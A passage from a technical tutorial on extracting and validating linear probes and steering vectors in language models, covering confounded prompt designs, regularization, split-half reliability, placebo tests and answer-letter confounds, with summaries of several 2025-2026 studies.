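In the design with only long formal letters and short casual messages, the activations were (3, 4) for the letters and (1, 1) for the messages. A probe with weights (1, 0) uses only the first entry, and one with weights (0, 1) uses only the second. With thresholds halfway between the classes, both classify every prompt in this design correctly. If the first entry represents tone and the second length, the first probe labels the short formal note at (3, 1) formal and the second labels it casual.

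Δ always contains the sum of the two effects, but a trained probe can rely on any mixture of them. It tends to give more weight to the feature that varies less within each class. We can't tell which feature it uses from its accuracy on more letters and messages of the same kinds.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined a case like this in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, using the model Qwen3-14B. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which they treated as tests of deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means choosing the best explanation). A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out questions.

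Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the effects of source benchmark, number of answer options and response length from the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, against 33.3% for chance, and they concluded that task format explained the whole separation. But each benchmark supplied exactly one type of reasoning, so removing the effect of the benchmark also removed the information about reasoning type. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three types of reasoning separately. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal, but they did not test removing only the effects of option count and response length.

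The study shows that 100% accuracy is no evidence for separate representations of reasoning, because the design completely confounds the type of reasoning with the benchmark it comes from. The number of answer options doesn't fully explain the accuracy, since the probe remained almost perfect on the two benchmarks with four options each. The remaining differences could be in vocabulary, subject or reasoning. Separating them would require several types of reasoning within the same benchmark and format.

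### More entries than prompts

With few prompts, even perfect accuracy on the training data means little. A probe on activations with 4,000 entries has 4,000 weights and an intercept, so it can fit any labelling of 4,001 prompts unless their activations happen to be linearly related. With 8,002 prompts, it can still fit half of all possible labellings. A researcher should test the probe on new prompts and check that its accuracy on them falls to chance after training on shuffled labels.

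When many directions separate the classes perfectly, the penalty on the weights selects one of them. A vanishing penalty leads logistic regression to the maximum-margin direction. A very strong one keeps the weights so small that every predicted probability stays near the share of positives, ȳ. With label yᵢ equal to 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, the fitted weights then point along

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)hᵢ,

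where the Σ denotes a sum over prompts. This is a multiple of Δ.

Sadeghi and Becker used the formula (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ because Σ has no inverse when there are fewer prompts than vector entries. As λ approaches zero, the direction becomes the part of Δ perpendicular to all the within-class variation in the sample. It then gives every positive training prompt one score and every negative prompt another, however much the prompts within each class differ.

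The effect of a given penalty depends on the model's within-class variance. Sadeghi and Becker found that this variance averaged about 0.01 per entry in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model, so a penalty of λ = 1 is heavy for the Llama model and negligible for the Gemma model. Sadeghi and Becker set λ as a multiple of each model's average variance, which makes results comparable across models.

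### Accurate probes can point in different directions

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared three extractors on the same activations. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt asking for JSON and a user message asking for plain prose. They used the activation before the answer to try to predict which instruction the model would follow.

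| Method | Best balanced accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| difference-of-means, Δ | 0.81 | 14 |
| Σ⁻¹Δ | 0.97 | 26 |
| logistic regression | 0.92 | 20 |

A classifier given only the type of conflict, the styles of the two prompts and which instruction came from the system reached an accuracy of 0.80 without access to the activations. Σ⁻¹Δ was well above this baseline, but Δ was barely above it. Shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to about 0.50, so the large number of entries doesn't explain the result.

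Averaged across layers, the absolute cosine similarity was 0.022 between Δ and Σ⁻¹Δ, 0.069 between Δ and logistic regression, and 0.296 between Σ⁻¹Δ and logistic regression. For two random directions in an activation with 4,096 entries, it would typically be about 0.012. The low measured values are mathematically possible. If the largest variance along any direction is κ times the smallest, the cosine between Δ and Σ⁻¹Δ is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ), so a cosine of 0.022 requires κ above about 8,000. Balp-Straffon and colleagues added a penalty of only 10⁻⁶ to the covariance, so directions with little variance had a large influence on the weights.

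They also steered the model towards following the system prompt on four of the 41 conflicts. Without steering, it followed the prompt in 13.2% of coherent answers. Σ⁻¹Δ raised this only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. The best vector was the average of four logistic-regression probes, one for each conflict. It reached 53.0% at its best strength. At a lower strength, the individual probes reached 11% to 26% and their average reached 39.5%. Averaging may have helped by reducing components specific to one conflict. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not test Δ for steering, so the experiment doesn't compare it with probe weights.

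Δ can also classify well but steer badly. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues gave Gemma 2-2B questions about real and invented entities, including places. They compared Δ with a direction taken from the model's output weights for words that often begin cautious or confident answers. Both directions separated invented from real entities almost perfectly, although their cosine similarity was only 0.11. Adding Δ made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. Because the prompts contrasted invented entities with real ones, rather than refusals with answers, Δ could represent whether an entity is invented without being the direction that makes the model refuse.

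### Limiting the probe to directions that affect the output

Some directions help a probe classify but have little effect on what the model writes. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, excluded these directions during training. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the model's output scores before they become probabilities, and let p be the probabilities of the next token. Shafran and Geva compute

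G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a small step v, the number vᵀGv measures how strongly the step changes the probabilities.

They averaged G over prompts and over the current token and the next seven, then kept the leading eigenvectors, which are the directions with the largest effects. After each training step, they projected the probe's weights onto the space spanned by these directions. They called the result a causal probe.

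The experiments covered 50 concepts in four models. With 128 directions, the median detection accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for an ordinary probe. The steering score, which combined expression of the concept with fluency, improved in every model:

| Model | Median improvement over an ordinary probe |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 118% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% |

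Ordinary probes therefore put some of their weight where it helps detection but does little for steering. Causal probes often performed about as well as difference-of-means, which needs no correction. Before any restriction, Δ had 26.4% more effect on the output per unit of length than the ordinary probe's weights.

The restriction can't fix a badly designed set of prompts. If formal text is always longer, and both formality and length affect what the model writes, both can remain in the permitted space. A causal probe may then steer strongly towards longer answers instead of more formal ones.

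### When to use a probe

A trained probe is a good choice for detecting a concept in new prompts that resemble the training prompts. Its advantage over Δ depends on the other features varying together as they did in training. In the example with correlation 0.8, the probe was 80% accurate and Δ was 69%. The probe's accuracy falls to 65% if the two entries are uncorrelated in new prompts, and to 62% if their correlation is −0.8. Δ stays at 69% in both cases because it uses only the first entry.

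A probe can also suppress a nuisance factor that the researcher has measured, such as the answer letter. The factor has to vary within both classes of the training set, or the probe can't learn to offset it. With enough labelled examples, the researcher can instead estimate the nuisance vector and make the probe's weights orthogonal to it. This constraint also removes any part of the concept direction that lies along the nuisance vector.

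For steering, Δ from the same prompts is a better starting point, and the researcher can still use a probe to decide when to apply it. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" only on questions that a probe flagged. They aimed to keep at least 80% of the extra abstentions on uncertain wrong answers and no more than half of the unwanted abstentions on questions the model had answered correctly. The probe protected correct answers, but the method met the target on only one of the three models, Qwen.

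## Testing what the vector recovered

A vector may contain more than the concept even if it steers well or comes out the same from new prompts. Five checks can show what else it contains. The earlier checks mostly reuse activations the researcher already has, and the later ones need new prompts.

### Resample contexts, not pairs

The researcher first computes the vector twice, once from each half of the data, and takes the cosine between the two results. A low cosine means the vector depends heavily on which prompts were in the set.

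The pairs have to be split into halves by the units that the researcher sampled independently. Suppose a researcher rewords each of 20 questions 20 times to get 400 pairs. A random split of the pairs puts versions of every question in both halves, so the halves can agree closely even if 20 other questions would have given a different vector. Putting all versions of a question in the same half avoids this. In a fixed-anchor design, the halves should contain different wordings of the anchor as well as different baselines.

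How stable a direction appears can depend heavily on what varies between runs. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fits a direction to 941 people's choices between pairs of answers. Directions from fully trained runs with different random seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.9999, and those from different splits of the data had a similarity of 0.86. When the data was split into two halves with no users in common, the similarity fell to 0.37, although part of that drop comes from having half as many users.

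Agreement between halves also gives an estimate of accuracy, provided the errors are independent. Let the two vectors be v + e₁ and v + e₂, with errors of equal length at right angles to v and to each other. Their cosine r is then the product of their cosines with v, so each half has a cosine of √r with v. Averaging the two halves halves the squared error, which gives the full-data vector a cosine of

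√(2r / (1 + r)).

The expression under the square root is the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing. For r = 0.80, the full vector has a cosine of 0.94 with v.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, report data that fit this calculation. They had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 contrasts, such as honesty against deception, and took differences of means. Vectors computed from independent sets of 8 stories per side agreed at 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, 16 times as many, the squared error should be a sixteenth as large, which predicts agreement of 0.91 to 0.93. They measured agreement in that range. Vectors from two halves of the full set agreed at 0.994 or better.

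Classification accuracy would not have revealed the problem with the small sets. The 8-story vectors still ranked a new positive story above a new negative one 81% to 93% of the time, because an error spread over thousands of vector entries adds little to any one score. Similarly, the preference directions whose cosine similarity was 0.37 gave scores that correlated at 0.92.

### Repeatable but wrong

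The formula fails when both halves contain the same error. If the vectors are v + b + e₁ and v + b + e₂, their agreement shows how close they are to v + b, whatever b is. Psychologists distinguish reliability, the agreement between repeated measurements, from validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

The earlier fixed-anchor example had a concept of length 4, an anchor peculiarity of length 2 and baseline words that deviate by about 3. Splitting 100 baseline words into two lists of 50 gives these results:

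| Split | Agreement between halves | Cosine with the concept implied by √r | Actual cosine of each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| same anchor in both halves | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.89 |
| a different anchor wording in each half | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The lower agreement in the second row is the more reliable result, but it is still too high if both wordings share a fault, such as the slang meaning of "bread".

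*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) shows the same gap with the seven prompt types described earlier. Resampling within a type barely changed the vector, so it would not have revealed that the vectors from some types had a cosine of only 0.07 with each other. Those vectors are 86 degrees apart, so at least one must be 43 degrees or more from any single concept direction.

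### What convergence and agreement predict

Braun also measured how many pairs a vector needs. For each of 36 behaviours, the study drew subsets of 15 to 150 answer-letter pairs, 25 at each size, and compared their vectors with the vector from all 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures measure convergence on the 500-pair average, which includes each subset's pairs.

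The behaviours that converged faster were also easier to steer. Both results depend on how well the individual differences agree in direction. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the averaged vector Δ, and in the least steerable it was more than four times as long. A difference four times as long as Δ typically has a cosine of about 0.25 with it. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 such differences gives a vector whose cosine with Δ is about 0.93, close to what Braun measured. Convergence speed therefore adds little information once the researcher knows how well the differences agree in direction.

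Several studies have tested which measurements of the training activations predict steering:

| Measurement | What it compares | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| directional agreement | each pair's difference with Δ | larger effects, fewer answers moved the wrong way |
| separability along Δ | gap between class means with the spread within classes | the same two outcomes |
| signal-to-noise ratio | ‖Δ‖² with the total variance within both classes | how fast the target answer gains as steering strength rises |

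The first two results come from Braun's 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, where steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the work to six models and 38 datasets. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, and at 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. Directional agreement correlated with steerability nearly as strongly. All the tests used multiple-choice questions.

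Bhattarai and Alhanai then tested whether the signal-to-noise ratio also shows that Δ points in the right direction. In simulated activations with a known concept direction, the ratio correlated at 0.91 with how well Δ matched that direction. But the simulated nuisance features varied independently of the concept, so none were aliased with it. Suppose instead that every positive prompt and no negative prompt ends in an exclamation mark, whose effect e is as long as v and at right angles to it. This doubles ‖Δ‖² without changing the variance within classes, so the ratio doubles even though the cosine between Δ and v falls from 1 to 0.71.

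Braun's prompts with instructions to show or avoid the behaviour may be a real case of this. The vectors from these prompts had nearly converged with only 10 pairs, yet they steered no better than vectors from the other prompt types. If many pairs share the wording of an instruction, their differences will agree partly because of that wording.

### Placebo tests

A placebo test runs the same extractor on data that lacks the concept, most simply the negatives alone. PCA should then return a clearly different direction from the one it found with the positives included. A cosine near 1 between the two directions means the positives had no influence, which was the fault in repeng. Difference-of-means needs two groups, so the researcher splits the negatives at random and checks that the resulting vector is much shorter than Δ.

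With a fixed anchor, any baseline word can also take the anchor's place. If the vector for "desks" makes a model report thoughts of bread about as often as the bread vector does, the reports don't depend on bread.

Shuffled labels test for sampling noise and for extractors that ignore the labels. In matched pairs, the researcher flips a coin for each pair to decide which prompt counts as positive, computes the vector, and repeats this many times. Take the earlier example with 100 pairs, 4,000 entries, a concept of length 30 and a noise variance of 2 per entry of a difference. Δ has a length of about 31, and the shuffled vectors have a length of about

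√((900 + 8,000)/100) ≈ 9.4.

If most of the shuffled vectors are at least as long as Δ, the pairs provide no evidence of a common shift. The researcher should compare lengths before rescaling. About a tenth of the shuffled vectors' average squared length still lies along v, so a shuffled vector stretched to the length of Δ may steer noticeably.

Passing this test doesn't rule out a confound. An exclamation mark that appears in every positive prompt correlates with the labels just as the concept does, so shuffling the labels removes both correlations.

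### Replace the baseline set

A vector computed from a fixed anchor or a grand mean should also change little when the reference list is replaced. The researcher recomputes it with a second list from the same population, then with a list from a different population. A large change in the first test means that the lists are too short, while a large change in the second means that the vector's meaning depends on the comparison. In the invented example with general nouns and foods, the bread vector turned by 27 degrees and the milk vector by 45.

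The behavioural test should also use the new vectors, because a small change in direction can matter more than you would expect from the cosine similarity, as the audit of answer letters below shows.

### Estimate the vector again in each format

Comparing vectors computed separately for each format shows whether the concept shifts activations in the same direction in all of them, but sampling noise also lowers the cosine between formats. To correct for the noise, split each format's contrast pairs in half and compute the cosine between the two halves' vectors. If that cosine is r in both formats, divide the cosine between formats by r. A cosine of 0.40 between formats would be a good result if r is 0.43, since the corrected value is 0.93, but a bad result if r is 0.99, since noise can't explain the low cosine.

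Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories in five formats, such as plain text or an assistant's reply. In Qwen3-8B, vectors from different formats had average cosines of roughly 0.92 to 0.97. This is an easy test, because they averaged activations over the same story text in every format. They also left out one language, genre or story-writing model during extraction, and the vectors still sorted the omitted stories almost perfectly. The vectors therefore transfer well across model-written stories, although a habit that all the stories share would also transfer.

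*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives less uniform results. It compares vectors for four kinds of cue that can influence a model's answer. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, and the fourth aligned with none of them. For one cue, the vectors from two datasets and from the pooled data had similarities of 0.72 to 0.91, but the vector from a third dataset did not align with them. That vector came from layer 3, which may explain the mismatch. Comparing every format at the same layer avoids this ambiguity.

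### Change what the answer letters mean

The last check tests the vector on a format that wasn't used to extract it. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) kept their vectors fixed and changed only how the test questions encoded the answers.

Gao and colleagues' main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviour in context as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking on a boat is expected for a chef but taboo for an engineer. During extraction, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. The researchers recorded activations just before the model answered, then subtracted those for one context from those for a matched context with a different label. At that point, a prompt whose answer is "expected" also prepares the model to write "C", so the label and the letter always change together.

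Gao and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters at about three quarters of their depth, using up to 512 test pairs for each contrast between labels. They subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. The table shows how far steering shifted the model's preference, in log-probability, towards the target's old letter and towards the letter that now had the target meaning.

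| Meanings of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the target meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (as in extraction) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The top row alone would look like a successful steering vector. The other five show that most of the effect belonged to the letters.

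A factorial test then crossed the six meanings with six row orders and three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), making 108 conditions. The effect depended more on a label's place in its sequence (C, Z and 3 are all third) than on the row where it appeared. The effect was weaker for X/Y/Z and 1/2/3 than for A/B/C. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception to the main result, shifting more towards the meaning (2.20) than towards the sequence position (1.55), while the shifts in Mistral-7B were 0.35 and 2.02. The confidence intervals came from resampling whole groups of prompts with the same setting and behaviour, and across the main analyses they were 9% to 30% wider than intervals from resampling pairs.

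Gao and colleagues also split each vector into two parts, using the directions that most affect the model's choice between letters. The part along those directions had 15.4% of the squared length and retained 96.3% of the letter effect. The remainder had a cosine of about 0.92 with the full vector but retained only 1.0% of the effect. Two vectors can therefore have a high cosine similarity but very different effects on the model.

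Gao and colleagues reduced the problem by extracting a vector under each of the six assignments of labels to letters and averaging the vectors, so that every label appeared equally often behind every letter. The averaged vector favoured meaning over sequence position in three of the four models and nearly balanced the two in Mistral. Averaging reduced the effect under the original assignment from 4.62 to 1.26, but raised the effect when the model answered with the label words from 2.85 to 3.91. They tested the letter effect on the same six assignments they had averaged over, so a new one would have been a harder test.

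The result also varied by task. Letters dominated on average in a test of logical relations between sentences, but meaning dominated in a test of judgements about everyday actions. The everyday-actions test used different layers and a different steering strength, which may have contributed to the difference.

A steering vector can affect written answers differently from multiple-choice answers, even when it doesn't matter which option is labeled A and which B. Gao and colleagues tested published contrastive activation addition vectors on Llama 2 chat models. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers, and swapping A and B hardly changed it. But the vector did not increase refusals in written answers, where the average change was −0.13 on a ten-point scale. The sycophancy vector produced a rise of 1.11 in written answers but no gain on multiple choice.

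### Test on questions the model already answers correctly

A vector can also seem to fix a failure when it only makes one answer more likely. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a failure of logic in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model accepted nearly every valid inference, such as "Bob is a friend of Alice" from "Alice is a friend of Bob". But it also accepted "Alice is married to Alice" from "Alice is married to Bob", and it recognized none of the 4,957 contradictions in one test.

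Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the mean activation of failures from that of successes at layer 13 of 16. They describe the training examples in two ways, but in both, the successes and failures also differ in the word the model outputs, "contradiction" or "entailment", so success is confounded with the output label. Steering only on the contradiction questions brought accuracy to 100%, but a vector that just pushed the model towards the word "contradiction" would do the same.

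Their test, cross-rule transfer, applies the vector to related questions that use the same labels and that the model already answers correctly. If the vector had improved the model's logic, those answers should have stayed correct. On 500 valid inferences, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model called 298 of them contradictions. A vector extracted with PCA reduced accuracy to 44.2%, so changing the extraction method didn't help.

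The controls vary in strength:

- **Position.** Steering only at the final label reproduced the full improvement, while steering only during the model's written reasoning had no effect. This is strong evidence that the vector acted on the output word.
- **Direct bias.** Adding a constant to the label's output score matched the vector's accuracy on the original questions and on three other tests. The match on one of those three, CLUTRR, says little, because both methods scored 50% and so did the unsteered model.
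- **Shuffled labels.** A vector from shuffled successes and failures also turned every answer into "contradiction". The activations probably vary so much along the label direction that a random regrouping leaves a small difference along it, which rescaling then enlarges. Its sign should be random, so one shuffle is not enough.
- **Another model.** After a linear conversion, the vector raised Qwen-3.5-9B's accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%. Both models may represent the label words in similar ways.

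Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength fixed the contradictions without ruining the valid inferences. But in their table, accuracy on the original questions is 100% at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and collapses only at 1.5, the strength used for the audit. They give no cross-rule results for the lower strengths, so some of the damage may come from steering too strongly. They also didn't measure the cosine between the vector and the model's output weights for the two labels, which would have tested their explanation directly.

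Extracting the vector from both kinds of question would address the design fault. The researcher needs correct and incorrect answers for each output label, including valid inferences that the model wrongly calls contradictions. If the model never makes that mistake, the researcher needs another prompt or model to produce examples of it.

### Why successful steering can't certify a direction

A vector that passes every behavioural test may still differ from the concept direction. As described in the first section, Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that adding any multiple of a direction z to the vector leaves the first-order effect of steering unchanged if Jz = 0, where J describes how the later layers convert small changes in the activation into changes in the output.

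The argument works only if such a z exists. J varies from prompt to prompt, and z must satisfy Jz = 0 for all of them, so more varied prompts leave fewer candidates. The first-order approximation also becomes less accurate as steering gets stronger. In practice, however, a direction with almost no effect is enough to cause the problem, because behavioural measurements are noisy.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea by adding random directions at right angles to the steering vector. They used five traits, 50 contrast pairs per trait, and the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Over ten random directions per trait, classifier scores with and without the added direction differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. With 50 directions, the averages for single traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. In one further test, the differences reached about 0.7 for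 truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

These results show that many directions hardly change a trait score, but those directions may still affect the later layers. In a separate test, adding a direction with the same length as the steering vector changed Qwen's output scores by 85% to 105% as much as steering did, and Llama's by 54% to 84%. The trait classifiers may not measure these changes. In the main experiment, the added vectors had length one, so if the steering vector was much longer, they barely changed its direction.

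Venkatesh and Kurapath also report that adding the perpendicular direction changed the output less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. This is expected from the geometry for almost any random direction, because the replacement removes the original vector as well as adding a new one. They estimate how many directions the model ignores by counting those in which activations hardly vary over 200 prompts, but the later layers could still respond to a push in those directions.

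Aliasing is a separate problem with a different remedy. Suppose the later layers ignore the third entry of an activation. No behavioural test can then distinguish (2, 0, 0) from (2, 0, 5), but the researcher can by measuring the activations. If changing only the concept shifts them by (2, 0, 0), the 5 is not part of the concept direction. Closer measurement doesn't help when every contrast pair sets a long formal letter against a short casual message, because tone and length always change together. The researcher can separate them by adding a short formal note to the examples.

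Better pairs therefore fix aliasing, but not non-identifiability when the researcher observes only behaviour. A nuisance factor can also lie in a direction that doesn't affect behaviour. Steering would then never reveal the factor, but the rank test would if the researcher had listed it.

### An example audit

In a hypothetical example, a researcher wants a vector for admitting uncertainty. The data are 20 questions with 20 rewordings each, and option "A" is always the confident answer and "B" the uncertain one. Adding Δ raises the share of uncertain answers from 50% to 90%.

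Vectors computed from random halves of the 400 pairs agree at 0.99, but vectors from halves with different questions agree at only 0.80. The pairs cover only 20 independent contexts, so more rewordings would barely help, and the researcher writes 80 new questions instead. Shuffling the labels gives vectors much shorter than Δ, which rules out sampling noise as the main explanation for Δ.

The researcher then swaps the letters in the test questions, and the vector makes the model choose the confident answer, because that answer is now labeled "B". The concept and letter columns in the design are identical, which the rank test would have shown before extraction. A new vector extracted from pairs with balanced letters has a cosine of 0.45 with the old one. If the letter's effect is at right angles to the concept's, the letter's part of the old vector was about twice as long as the concept's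 part.

The balanced vector makes the model choose uncertain answers more often, whichever letter labels them, but its written answers sound as confident as before. The researcher extracts a second vector from written answers, and its cosine with the balanced vector is only 0.20. Within each format, vectors extracted from separate halves of the questions have a cosine of 0.90. Correcting for this noise raises the cosine between formats only to 0.22, so the concept shifts the model's activations in different directions in the two formats. Adding more multiple-choice questions can't remove that difference. To steer written answers, the researcher should use the vector extracted from them and test it on new questions, including some that the model can answer with justified confidence.
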